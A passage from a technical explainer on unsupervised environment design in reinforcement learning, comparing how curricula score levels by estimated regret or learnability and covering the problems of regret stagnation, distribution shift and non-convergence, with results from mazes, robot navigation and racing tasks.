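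Performance in that setting depended heavily on the number of edits. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues normally made seven to ten edits per copy. Making only one lowered performance by about 40%, and making three lowered it by about 15%, while making 20 changed it by about 2%. The student may have little new to learn from a copy that barely differs from its parent, even though the smallest edits should change regret least.

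## Do the scores used in practice measure regret?

The guarantees for Robust PLR and ACCEL assume that the curator picks levels by regret, but neither method can compute it. The curator can estimate the student's return on a level by having the student play it, but the best achievable return is much harder to find. In a simple maze, a shortest-path algorithm can find it, but for a walker on rough ground, the curator would need an optimal policy trained for each of the thousands of levels it scores.

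PAIRED uses an antagonist's return in place of the best possible return. PLR and ACCEL have no second agent, so they estimate regret from the student's own episodes, usually with one of two formulas.

### Positive value loss and Maximum Monte Carlo

Positive value loss (PVL) is built from δ, the prediction error in PLR's original score:

PVL = (1/*T*) Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)^(*k*−*t*) δₖ , 0 )

*T* is the length of the episode, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later errors. If γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is the return the student collected from step *t* onwards minus the return it predicted. PVL sets negative differences to zero and then takes the average. An episode whose return exceeds the prediction shows that the level allows a higher return than the student usually gets.

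Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) looks more like the definition of regret:

MaxMC = (1/*T*) Σₜ (*R*max − *V*(*s*ₜ))

*R*max, the highest return the student has ever collected on the level, stands in for the best achievable return. *V*, the student's predicted return, stands in for its usual performance. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* notes that the formula suits only tasks whose reward comes at the end. Partway through an episode, *V* covers only the rewards still to come, while *R*max covers the whole episode.

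The table gives both scores for four kinds of level, assuming that reaching the goal is worth 1, that γ and λ are 1, and that throughout the episode the student predicts its exact success rate on that level.

| Level | Success rate | True regret | Average PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Solvable, never yet solved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
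| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the mastered level, the student predicts a return of 1 and gets 1, so PVL and MaxMC are both 0. On the level it solves half the time, it predicts 0.5. Each success beats that prediction by 0.5 and each failure counts as zero, so PVL averages 0.25. MaxMC is the best return minus the prediction, or 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the solvable level it has never solved, the student predicts 0, gets 0 and has a best return of 0, so both scores are 0. They are also 0 on an unsolvable level, although the true regret is 1 on the solvable level and 0 on the unsolvable one.

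If the student solves a level once in a hundred attempts, *R*max rises to 1 and the MaxMC score jumps from 0 to 0.99, which is the true regret. PVL barely changes, averaging about 0.01.

If the predictions were accurate, MaxMC would equal regret on every level that the student has solved at least once, and the average PVL would equal *p*(1 − *p*), the learnability of the level. Both scores would then be useful.

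### Two mazes that look alike

Accurate predictions are often impossible, because a student that sees only nearby cells can't tell which maze it is in. Suppose two equally common mazes look the same until the last few steps, and the student solves one 100% of the time and the other 50% of the time. Its best prediction is 0.75 for both.

In the mastered maze, every episode's return is 0.25 above the prediction, so PVL is 0.25. In the other maze, only half are, so PVL is 0.125. PVL therefore ranks the mastered maze above the one the student still needs to practise. MaxMC is 0.25 for both. A third maze that looked the same but that the student had never solved would score lowest under both formulas.

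These errors arise whenever the network has to make one prediction for several levels. Better training wouldn't remove them, since 0.75 is already the correct average. They bias the scores in favour of levels that the student already solves.

### What "No Regrets" measured

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice in four environments. Two used JaxNav, in which a simulated wheeled robot crosses an 11 × 11 metre map to reach a goal, sensing obstacles with a laser rangefinder. One of these had a single robot and the other had four. The third environment was Minigrid, the familiar maze task, here with 60 walls, and the fourth was XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with three million combinations of rules and goals.

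They measured how well the scores correlated with success rate in one-robot JaxNav. They took the best student trained by PLR with MaxMC, ran it on random levels, and collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The student then replayed each level in ten parallel copies, and they compared the level's scores with the student's success rate on it. The correlation was 0.61 for MaxMC and 0.51 for PVL, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. PLR's original score, which takes the absolute value of the errors, had a correlation of only 0.07.

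Rutherford and colleagues didn't calculate regret for these levels, but their result shows that the scores are poor estimates of it. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, regret on a solvable level is one minus the success rate, so true regret would have a correlation of −1 with success. Unsolvable levels would weaken that correlation, but even if the whole lowest tenth of the sample had been unsolvable, it would still be roughly −0.5, whereas the measured correlations are positive.

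The test covers one student in one environment, JaxNav, which may be unfavourable for MaxMC. JaxNav gives small rewards and penalties at every step, but MaxMC assumes that the reward comes at the end. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the main cause is poor prediction under a limited view, as in the example of the two mazes.

In the first version of their paper, Rutherford and colleagues also examined the levels the curators stored. Averaged over training, the student's success rate on stored levels was about 85% with PLR and between 94% and 97% with ACCEL. The student solved the median stored level at least 95% of the time. Average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.25, and it was just as low among the 50 highest-scoring levels.

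These figures describe the levels in the buffer, not the exact share of training spent on them, because a curator replays some levels more often than others. But the top-ranked levels were no better, so much of the training must have gone to levels from which the student could learn little more. The average success rate in a comparable random sample was 0.69. The curators had apparently filtered out levels the student never solved and kept those it always solved. This bias may also affect which goal the student learns.

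### Sampling for learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability, measures the success rate directly and doesn't use the student's predictions.

1. The student plays a large batch of random levels without learning from them, 5,000 at a time in JaxNav and 25,000 in Minigrid.
2. The curator computes *p*(1 − *p*) for each level from the student's success rate *p*, and keeps the highest-scoring 100 levels in JaxNav or 1,000 in Minigrid.
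3. The student trains on levels drawn at random from this set. In Minigrid, half of its training levels are fresh random ones.
4. After 50 updates, or 100 in Minigrid, the curator discards the set and builds a new one.

The factor *p* is the chance of a successful episode to learn from, and 1 − *p* is the room for improvement. Their product, *p*(1 − *p*), is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Rutherford and colleagues take the formula from Georgios Tzannetos and others, who showed in two simple learning settings that picking the level with the highest *p*(1 − *p*) gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

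| Success rate *p* | Learnability *p*(1 − *p*) | Regret on a solvable level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

Learnability is the same for a level that the student solves 10% of the time and one that it solves 90% of the time, but regret is nine times higher on the first.

Measuring success rates takes many extra episodes, but they add little time in a simulator that runs thousands of levels in parallel, because the student doesn't learn from them. In Minigrid, they took about 2 of every 38 seconds. The method would be much less attractive with a slow simulator.

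Rutherford and colleagues also tested whether the exact formula matters by giving the same score to every level that the student solved sometimes but not always. This uniform score did worse than *p*(1 − *p*), but it beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav, and PLR in XLand-Minigrid. So excluding levels that the student always or never solves accounts for part of the gain.

### Testing each student on its own worst levels

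Researchers usually test students on a few hand-designed mazes, which is a poor measure of their worst-case performance. Rutherford and colleagues instead drew 10,000 random solvable levels and had each student play each level ten times. They then picked the levels where each student did worst, such as the bottom 1%, and had the student replay them. They averaged the success rate over the replays only, because some levels would land in the worst group through bad luck alone. This average is called the conditional value at risk.

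Learnability sampling did best on the worst levels in all four environments. The table gives a related measure from the pairwise comparisons, which is how many of 10,000 levels students solved at least 90% of the time, averaged over runs. PLR and ACCEL use MaxMC here.

| Method | JaxNav, one robot | JaxNav, four robots | Minigrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 9,386 | 7,096 | 9,643 |
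| PLR | 9,625 | 6,843 | 9,820 |
| ACCEL | 9,459 | 4,943 | 9,836 |
| Learnability sampling | 9,797 | 8,284 | 9,864 |

With four robots, PLR and ACCEL both did worse ranking levels by MaxMC than domain randomization did without ranking them. But in Minigrid, learnability sampling beat ACCEL by only 28 levels in 10,000.

Domain randomization was a strong baseline in this comparison. Rutherford and colleagues tuned the learning algorithm on JaxNav to make domain randomization perform well, then used those settings for every method. They tuned the settings specific to learnability sampling with 60 runs, compared with 90 for PLR's and 270 for ACCEL's, so extra tuning doesn't explain learnability sampling's lead.

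Another test separates regret from the formulas used to estimate it. In one-robot JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues ran their own method with the score 1 − *p* and allowed it to sample only solvable levels, which makes the score close to true regret. Agents trained this way matched those trained with learnability sampling and solved 9,835 levels at least 90% of the time. Without the filter, the same score performed poorly because it selected unsolvable levels. So regret was a good guide for choosing levels in this environment, but the formulas estimated it poorly.

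### What learnability gives up

Learnability has no minimax regret guarantee like those for PAIRED and Robust PLR. Suppose the student solves one of two solvable levels 2% of the time and the other 90% of the time. The regrets are 0.98 and 0.1, but the learnability scores are about 0.02 and 0.09, so the curator ranks the easier level higher. A rare type of level on which the student nearly always fails could stay out of training for a long time.

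The score doesn't separate hard levels from impossible ones either, since *p* = 0 gives a score of 0 in both cases. Small samples can also give a solvable level a score of 0. If the student solves a level one time in ten and plays it eight times, it fails all eight with probability 0.43.

Learnability also applies only to tasks with two outcomes, success and failure. If the reward depends on speed, a student that always reaches the goal but takes 200 steps when 10 would be enough has a large regret but a learnability of 0. The task must be deterministic, too. If a hidden coin toss decided whether the goal opened, every policy would succeed half the time, and the level would keep the highest possible score even though there was nothing to learn. For tasks with graded rewards, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the student's return over repeated attempts, but they did not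 test this.

### Scoring the drop instead of the rise

PVL counts only episodes that go better than predicted, but a hard level should mostly produce episodes that go worse. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* therefore proposes Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), a score based on drops in the student's expectations.

Starting from step *t*, let *E*ₜ(*j*) be the reward collected over the next *j* steps plus the return predicted from there:

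*E*ₜ(*j*) = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(*j*−1) *r*ₜ₊ⱼ₋₁ + γ^*j* *V*(*s*ₜ₊ⱼ)

*G*ₜ(*n*) = max over *j* ≤ *n* of *E*ₜ(*j*) − *E*ₜ(*n*)

*G*ₜ(*n*) is the highest of these estimates minus the last one. MNA averages this difference over values of *n*, with weights set by λ, and then over all steps of the episode.

Suppose the student predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze and 0.8 when the goal comes into view, then takes a wrong turn and runs out of time, for a return of 0. The fall from its highest prediction to its final return is 0.8. PVL with λ = 1 gives this episode a score of 0, because the final return was below every prediction. If the prediction of 0.8 was accurate and the maze is deterministic, 0.8 is a lower bound on the best achievable return, because a policy could repeat the student's moves up to that point and continue from there.

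MNA also ranks the two similar-looking mazes correctly. With a prediction of 0.75 for both and λ = 1, the mastered maze scores 0, because its episodes never end below the prediction. In the other maze, half the episodes end with a return of 0, which is 0.75 below the prediction, so the score is 0.375.

MNA can score a level wrongly when the student's prediction is too optimistic. A student that sees the goal behind a wall may predict success even though no route exists, and MNA would then give an unsolvable maze a high score. The rule that a level scores 0 without a recorded success prevents this, but then a solvable level that the student has never solved again gets the same score as an impossible one.

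### Paying the generator step by step

The same work introduces Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen), which uses MNA to train a generator. Earlier learned generators received only one reward per finished maze, which gave little information about which walls had helped. DEGen starts with a blank maze, and the generator fills each cell when it first enters the student's 5 × 5 view, before the student moves.

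PVL, MaxMC and MNA are all averages over the student's steps, so DEGen can divide the score among the generator's actions. If the student takes its steps *a* to *b* between one action of the generator and the next, the generator's reward for the earlier action is

(1/*T*) Σₜ₌ₐ..ᵦ *G*ₜ

where *G*ₜ is the contribution of step *t* to the score. The generator also never places walls that the student doesn't see, which would add noise to its learning.

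The researchers tested these methods in Minigrid, in a version of Minigrid where the student may need a key to open a door, and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The table gives success rates on hand-designed test levels, averaged over eight runs.

| Method | Minigrid | Minigrid with key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Learnability sampling | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
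| PLR with PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| DEGen with MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

The key version shows how much the choice of score can matter. In most random levels, the student can ignore the key and walk to the goal. On test levels that all required the key, PLR with PVL solved 3%, while domain randomization solved 52%. Replacing PVL with MNA and changing nothing else raised PLR's result to 84%.

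In Sokoban, however, ACCEL did much better with MaxMC than with MNA. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and the researchers suggest that most of the solvable ones are already hard. If so, a score that picks out hard levels would add little.

DEGen's results depended on both the MNA score and building the maze gradually. A generator that was trained on MNA but built the whole maze in advance reached only 0.34 in Minigrid and 0.08 in the key version. DEGen trained on PVL or MaxMC did no better than domain randomization.

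The researchers then trained students in larger key mazes and tested them on the original test levels. With 17 × 17 training mazes, DEGen and PLR with MNA scored about the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. With 21 × 21 mazes, DEGen scored 0.80 and PLR 0.43, which fits the expectation that random sampling fails as useful levels become rarer. But DEGen's generator slows training. A run took about 26 hours, compared with 7 for PLR and 11 for learnability sampling.

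The comparison with learnability sampling covers the three small environments but not the larger mazes, and it counts student updates rather than computing time. The paper doesn't describe any tuning of domain randomization, so its results are weaker evidence than those from JaxNav. According to the paper, learnability sampling does poorly in the key mazes because *p* depends only on how an episode ended.

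### Adding errors about what happens next

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, kept PVL and added a term to it. They split the regret of a single action into three parts: the error in the student's value estimate, the immediate reward lost by not taking the best action, and the loss in future value. PVL, they argue, reflects only the error in the value estimate. To capture part of the loss in future value, they train a separate network to predict the next observation and add its average error over the episode:

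estimated regret = PVL + α × average prediction error

The weight α was 1 in mazes and 1.5 in the two-legged walker task. Cho and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the prediction error limits how far a wrong model of the environment can distort the estimate of future value. That is an upper bound on one component of regret, so a large prediction error doesn't imply large regret. The student may do well on a level that the network predicts badly. Unlike the other scores, this one can be above zero on a level the student has never solved, but it can also be above zero on a level that can't be solved.

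TRACED also scores each level's co-learnability, Cho and colleagues' term for how much training on that level helps with others. After the student trains on a level, the curator averages the fall in estimated regret across the levels replayed in the next round. If the estimated regrets of three replayed levels change from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the co-learnability is (0.1 + 0 + 0.2)/3 = 0.1. The curator ranks each level by its estimated regret plus a multiple of its co-learnability. The measure is rough because the student trains on several levels in each round and any of them may have caused the improvement.

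TRACED otherwise follows ACCEL. On 12 test mazes, with ten runs per method, it reached a mean success rate of 0.66 after 10,000 updates. ACCEL reached 0.54 after 10,000 updates and 0.60 after 20,000. Robust PLR reached 0.65 after 20,000, so TRACED achieved about the same score in half as many updates. On six walker courses, with five runs, TRACED's mean return after 10,000 updates was 90, compared with 50 for ACCEL.

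It is unclear how much each addition contributed, because the paper reports two maze experiments that should be equivalent but give different results. Without the prediction-error term, the mean success rate was 0.40 in one and 0.60 in the other. Without co-learnability, it was 0.65 and 0.50. The full method scored 0.70 in both.

Cho and colleagues compared TRACED with learnability sampling only in four-robot JaxNav, with three runs and about a fifth of the training that Rutherford and colleagues had used. The two methods performed about equally well, and both beat Robust PLR. They compared TRACED with domain randomization in the mazes and the walker task, using the default settings of an existing code library but fewer parallel copies of the environment. Domain randomization reached 0.41 in the mazes after 20,000 updates, compared with 0.62 in ACCEL's original experiments, which used twice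 as many copies. TRACED's large lead over domain randomization may therefore be partly due to a weak baseline.

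## What goes wrong even when regret is known exactly?

Better estimates of regret would solve only part of the problem. A generator that maximizes regret can train a student badly even when a program can calculate regret exactly, as in a simple maze.

### Regret that no practice can remove

In a simple example, a corridor ends in a T-junction, with the goal just round the corner, on the left in one level and on the right in another. The correct turn earns 1, the wrong turn earns 0, and either turn ends the episode. The best achievable return is 1 on each level, since always turning left achieves it on one and always turning right achieves it on the other. But the student can't see the goal before turning, so the levels look identical and it has to act the same way on both. If it turns left with probability *x*, its regret is 1 − *x* when the goal is on the left and *x* when the goal is on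 the right. Its maximum regret is lowest at *x* = 0.5, where its regret is 0.5 on both levels.

Suppose the simulator also produces ordinary mazes, where the student's regret is 0.3 and practice would reduce it to 0. A generator that maximizes regret builds T-mazes instead, because the student's regret on them is 0.5. The student has nothing more to learn from T-mazes, so its regret on them stays at 0.5. The generator therefore keeps building them, and the student never practises on ordinary mazes. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem regret stagnation.

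The minimax regret rule compares students only by their largest regret. A student that guesses at T-junctions has a regret of 0.5 there, so its largest regret is 0.5 whether it has a regret of 0.3 in mazes or solves every maze perfectly. The rule ranks these two students equally, and training can end with either.

*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that hidden facts cause irreducible regret only when they call for conflicting actions. If the goal were always on the left and only the colour of the wall behind it varied, the student would lose nothing by not seeing the colour.

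*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) splits a student's expected regret on a fixed distribution of levels into two parts:

expected regret = (best average return of any single policy − student's average return) + irreducible regret

On an even mixture of the two T-mazes, every policy has an average regret of 0.5, so the irreducible part is 0.5 and the part in brackets is 0. In the ordinary mazes, the irreducible part is 0 and the part in brackets is 0.3. Training can reduce only the part in brackets, but the generator is rewarded for the sum, so it earns more from the T-mazes, where the agent can't improve.

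The problem disappears if the student can see everything. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) proves a result of this kind for MAESTRO, a method that applies environment design to two-player games. In a fully observable game where one player gains what the other loses, a student at equilibrium plays an equilibrium strategy in every environment in the curriculum. It can do so because it sees which environment it is in and responds to each separately.

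### Freezing what is settled

Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to solve a series of games instead of one. The student and the generator first play the ordinary minimax regret game until they reach equilibrium. The algorithm then freezes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the generator used, where a situation is everything the student has seen and done so far in the episode. It also bars the generator from using those levels again. The two then play a new game on the remaining levels, and the process repeats until the generator has used every level.

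In the example, the first game produces a student that guesses evenly at T-junctions. In the second game, the generator can choose only mazes, so the student practises mazes until its regret in them falls from 0.3 to 0, but it still guesses at T-junctions.

Beukman and colleagues call the final policy a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy. They prove that each new game leaves regret unchanged on the levels already used and cannot raise the largest regret on the rest, because the student could always keep its previous policy, so the final policy is still a minimax regret policy over all levels. "Bayesian" refers to another result, that in every situation that can arise, the policy acts as if it had started with some probabilities over the levels and updated them correctly from what it saw.

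Because the student's behaviour on earlier levels is frozen, when a remaining level looks just like an earlier one at first, the student has to start it the same way, even if a different start would suit the new level better. The policy's largest regret on the remaining levels is therefore the lowest possible only among policies that keep the frozen behaviour.

Requiring minimax regret separately in every situation would be simpler, but it can destroy the overall guarantee. Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with a bet. There are two levels, A and B, and a signal that matches the true level 99% of the time. After seeing the signal, the student bets $100 on which level it is in. Following the signal wins $98 on average and knowing the level would win $100, so a student that follows the signal has a regret of 2 on both levels.

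Minimax regret can be applied separately after each signal. After the signal for A, betting on A has a regret of 0 if the level is A and 200 if it is B, and betting on B has the reverse. The rule doesn't account for B having become unlikely, so a student that follows it bets on A or B with equal probability. It does the same after the signal for B. The student therefore ignores the signal, and its regret is 100 on both levels.

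### Levers, mazes and robots

Beukman and colleagues built an algorithm called ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) on top of Robust PLR. It trains on one level buffer for a fixed number of replays, 1,000 in the maze experiments, and then opens a new one. To decide whether a new level can enter, it repeats the student's actions on every level in the earlier buffers. If any of those levels produces exactly the same observations throughout, ReMiDi rejects the new level. If the observations match only at the start, the new level can enter, but the student learns only from the part of the episode after they diverge. ReMiDi uses a single network and only approximates the freezing in the theory.

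In one test, the student chooses among 64 levers, only one of which is correct. On half of the random levels, it can see which lever is correct, and it earns 1 for pulling that lever and −1 for any other. On the rest, the answer is hidden, and the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing averages about −9.7 when the answer is hidden, so the student's regret there is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, its regret is at most 2. A policy that pulls the wrong lever every time the answer is visible can therefore still be a minimax regret policy.

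This is close to what happened. Even with exact regret, Robust PLR trained its student almost entirely in environments where the answer was hidden, and the student failed when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's student chose correctly every time it could see the answer, and did as well as Robust PLR's student when it had to guess.

The maze results were similar. When half of the random levels were T-mazes, Robust PLR ended up replaying almost nothing else and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi did better. In another version, half the levels blanked out everything the student saw. Robust PLR trained almost exclusively on these blind levels, but its students still solved many test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's.

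The last experiment used four simulated robots. In ordinary levels, the robot had to walk forward despite disturbances to its movements. In the other levels, it had to guess an arbitrary action and received a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table shows returns on the walking task without disturbances, averaged over ten runs. The minimax adversary here is Robust PLR with the student's negated return as the score.

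| Robot | Robust PLR | Minimax adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed all these tasks to contain a lot of irreducible regret. They note that stagnation had not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy can often do well on all the levels, and partly because the usual scores are poor measures of regret, so the curator doesn't select very precisely for irreducible regret. The experiments therefore show how severe stagnation can be, but not how common it is. Beukman and colleagues expect it to matter more as regret estimates improve and environments become more complex.

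ReMiDi also needs to know whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level. It could check this exactly in these experiments, but Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that exact checks may be impractical elsewhere and suggest learning a model to predict the answer.

Learnability doesn't avoid the problem, because a student that guesses evenly solves each T-maze half the time, which gives the maze the highest possible score. A more direct approach is to reward the generator for the student's improvement. Li and colleagues use the total change in the student's performance across a set of evaluation environments, minus a penalty for uneven changes. A rise of 0.2 in each of two environments therefore gives a higher reward than a rise of 0.4 in one and no change in the other, because both total 0.4 but only the second is penalized. In principle, such a generator would gain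 nothing by repeating T-mazes once the student had stopped learning from them.

Limiting how often a student practises a level could also help. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, train a student along many sequences of increasingly difficult levels. In the first phase of their method, PATH, the student abandons a sequence if it has practised a level a set number of times without reaching a required return. This would remove T-mazes, but also solvable levels that needed more practice. In the second phase, PATH weights levels by positive value loss, which is high for levels the student solves half the time, so T-mazes could reappear.

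### When the curriculum changes the odds

Guessing evenly at the T-junction may be a poor choice. Suppose the goal is on the left 90% of the time in deployment. A student that turns left with probability *x* earns 0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*) on average. Always turning left earns 0.9, while the minimax regret policy, *x* = 0.5, earns 0.5. Beukman and colleagues' refinement keeps the even guess, so it doesn't help here.

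*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) traces the loss to a mismatch between training and deployment. Aleatoric parameters are facts about a level that the student can't work out from what it has seen so far, such as which side the goal is on. The student has to act on how common each possibility is, which it learns from its training levels. A generator that selects levels by regret changes those frequencies, an effect Jiang and colleagues call curriculum-induced covariate shift.

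The shift in level frequencies does harm only when the student can't tell which level it is in and the altered frequencies change the best action. For example, a self-driving car that trains mostly on roads with invisible ice may learn to drive slowly in all weather.

The simplest remedy is to take the hidden facts out of the generator's control. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. In the example, the generator would choose the walls of the maze, and the simulator would put the goal on the left 90% of the time. But then the generator could no longer give the student extra practice in rare conditions, such as ice.

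SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) keeps that ability and corrects what the student learns from each step instead:

1. The curator picks a level by regret, so rare conditions can appear often.
2. At each step, SAMPLR works out how likely each hidden fact would be in deployment, given what the student has seen so far.
3. It draws the hidden facts afresh from those probabilities and simulates the student's action in the altered copy.
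4. The student learns from the reward and next state in the copy, while the episode goes on in the original level.

Suppose the curator picks a T-maze with the goal on the right, and the student turns left. In the actual level, the student would earn 0. SAMPLR randomly chooses the goal's side again, with a 90% chance of left, so over many episodes the student learns that turning left is worth 0.9, however often the curator picks a goal on the right.

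Jiang and colleagues prove that at an approximate equilibrium, SAMPLR's student is close to optimal under the true probabilities in the situations that arise on every level, however rare. Training directly on the true distribution guarantees this only on average, so a student trained that way could still do badly in rare conditions.

### Apples, bananas and black ice

Jiang and colleagues first tested the effect in a game where the student crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one is correct in each level, and the student can't tell which. The reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. The apple is correct 70% of the time, so always eating it earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, while always eating the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.

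After 200 million steps, domain randomization reached an average return of about 1, largely because it struggled with the rooms. Robust PLR did worst, but with naive grounding it solved levels with more rooms and learned to eat the banana. SAMPLR is the same as naive grounding in this game because the hidden fact affects only the final reward.

The minimax regret policy would have done better than Robust PLR did. It eats the banana with probability 10/13, which makes its regret about 2.3 whichever fruit is correct. If it always reached the last room, it would earn about 2.8 under the true frequencies, close to the maximum of 3. Robust PLR seems to have done poorly mainly because it failed to settle. During training, the curator kept switching between levels where the apple was correct and levels where the banana was correct, so the student's best choice kept changing.

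The second test added invisible black ice to sections of the CarRacing tracks, making it impossible to brake or accelerate there. In the true distribution, the share of icy sections varies from track to track and averages about 6%. If the student has driven over 20 sections and 10 were icy, SAMPLR's estimate for the rest of the track rises to about 31%, and if none were icy, it falls to about 3%.

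The table shows average returns on the Formula 1 tracks over ten runs, after 5 million steps of training.

| Share of icy sections | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

On the true distribution, SAMPLR and naive grounding did equally well, so choosing icy levels more often did not make SAMPLR's student too cautious. SAMPLR did better on icier tracks, and the difference was statistically significant at ice rates of 40% and above. Only about one track in 2,100 has an ice rate above 40% under the true distribution, so a student trained without a curriculum would rarely see one.

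Robust PLR did worst at every level of ice, and its student met less ice in training than the one trained with domain randomization. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret was highest on ice-free tracks, because much higher returns are possible there. A regret-seeking curriculum can therefore make a hidden danger look rarer than it is, as well as more common.

SAMPLR assumes that the simulator can be set to any chosen state, which most simulators can do or can be made to do. It also assumes that the designer knows the true distribution of the hidden facts or can estimate it from samples. In the driving test, SAMPLR had the exact distribution and a second simulator as a perfect model of the world, so the results don't show how well it would work with estimates.

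The second assumption gives up part of the original aim of unsupervised environment design, which was to train agents without knowing how common different levels will be. SAMPLR needs this knowledge only for facts the student can't observe, so the designer must know how often roads are icy, but not which road layouts the car will face. Beukman and colleagues point to work by Samuel Garcin and others for cases where the designer can sample the levels of interest. That work uses a small sample to guide the generation of new levels.

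If the designer doesn't know the true frequencies, assuming they are equal may be a reasonable precaution, but precautions of this kind have drawbacks. *Learning Against Nature* (2026), a decision theory paper, analyses a decision-maker who minimizes worst-case regret without knowing how reliable the data are. This decision-maker draws weaker conclusions than the data support. If the data are informative, the decision-maker still learns the truth eventually, but much more slowly than someone who knows how reliable the data are.

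SAMPLR doesn't solve stagnation either. Its analysis assumes that any level possible in deployment is also possible in training. Beukman and colleagues object that a regret-seeking generator can stop producing some levels, for example by building only T-mazes. The student then never sees an ordinary maze, and correcting the odds at the T-junction doesn't help it learn to solve one.

### Training that circles the answer

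The guarantees for minimax regret, for Beukman and colleagues' refinement and for SAMPLR apply only once training has reached an equilibrium, at least approximately. The T-maze shows how training can miss one. Let *x* be the probability that the student turns left and *y* the probability that the generator puts the goal on the left. The student's average return is *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0.5. Suppose both sides repeatedly take a step in the direction that improves their own result, with a step size of 0.5:

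*x* ← *x* + *y* − 0.5

*y* ← *y* − *x* + 0.5

| Step | *x* (student turns left) | *y* (goal on the left) | Student's largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The student turns left too often, so the generator moves the goal to the right. The student then turns right more often, and at step 2 it has exactly the minimax regret policy. But most goals are now on the right, so it keeps shifting toward right turns and ends up with a worse policy than it started with. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it. The switching between apples and bananas looks like a version of the same problem. Training can also stall, as it did when PAIRED's racing tracks became simpler and its student never caught up.

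Neural networks make convergence harder to prove. Monette, Letcher and colleagues point out in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that the analysis of PAIRED assumes the student chooses from a finite list of policies. In practice, training adjusts the weights of two networks, and the minimax theorem behind PAIRED's guarantee doesn't apply to those weights. They think PAIRED is unlikely to reach an equilibrium.

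NCC (NonConvex-Concave optimization) replaces the generator network with a list of probabilities, one for each level in a buffer. After each round, the curator raises the probability of levels with high scores. Its objective also includes a bonus for spreading its choices, equal to α times the entropy of the list.

The bonus prevents the curator's best response from jumping. Without it, the curator would do best to put every goal on the right when the student's *x* is 0.6, and every goal on the left when *x* is 0.4. With α = 0.5, its best response at *x* = 0.6 is to put 60% of goals on the right, and this share changes smoothly with *x*. The curator also learns much faster than the student, so it stays close to its best response. The student can then improve against a nearly fixed target instead of one that keeps cycling.

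Monette and colleagues prove that this process converges, in a limited sense, under these conditions:

- The buffer holds a fixed, finite set of levels, and each keeps at least a small probability.
- Episodes have a maximum length, and rewards are bounded.
- The student's policy changes smoothly with its weights and gives every action some minimum probability.
- The curator's score is regret or the negative of the student's return, so that the curator gains what the student loses.
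- The two step sizes are small enough, and the student's is much smaller than the curator's.

Under these conditions, training produces at least one version of the student that is almost stationary, meaning that a small change in its weights would hardly improve its result against the curator's best response. This guarantee is only local, so a very different set of weights might have a much lower largest regret. Monette and colleagues also leave open whether the last version is almost stationary. The bound on the number of steps is loose. Halving the tolerance can multiply the bound by 16, and doubling the length of already long episodes can multiply it by about 64.

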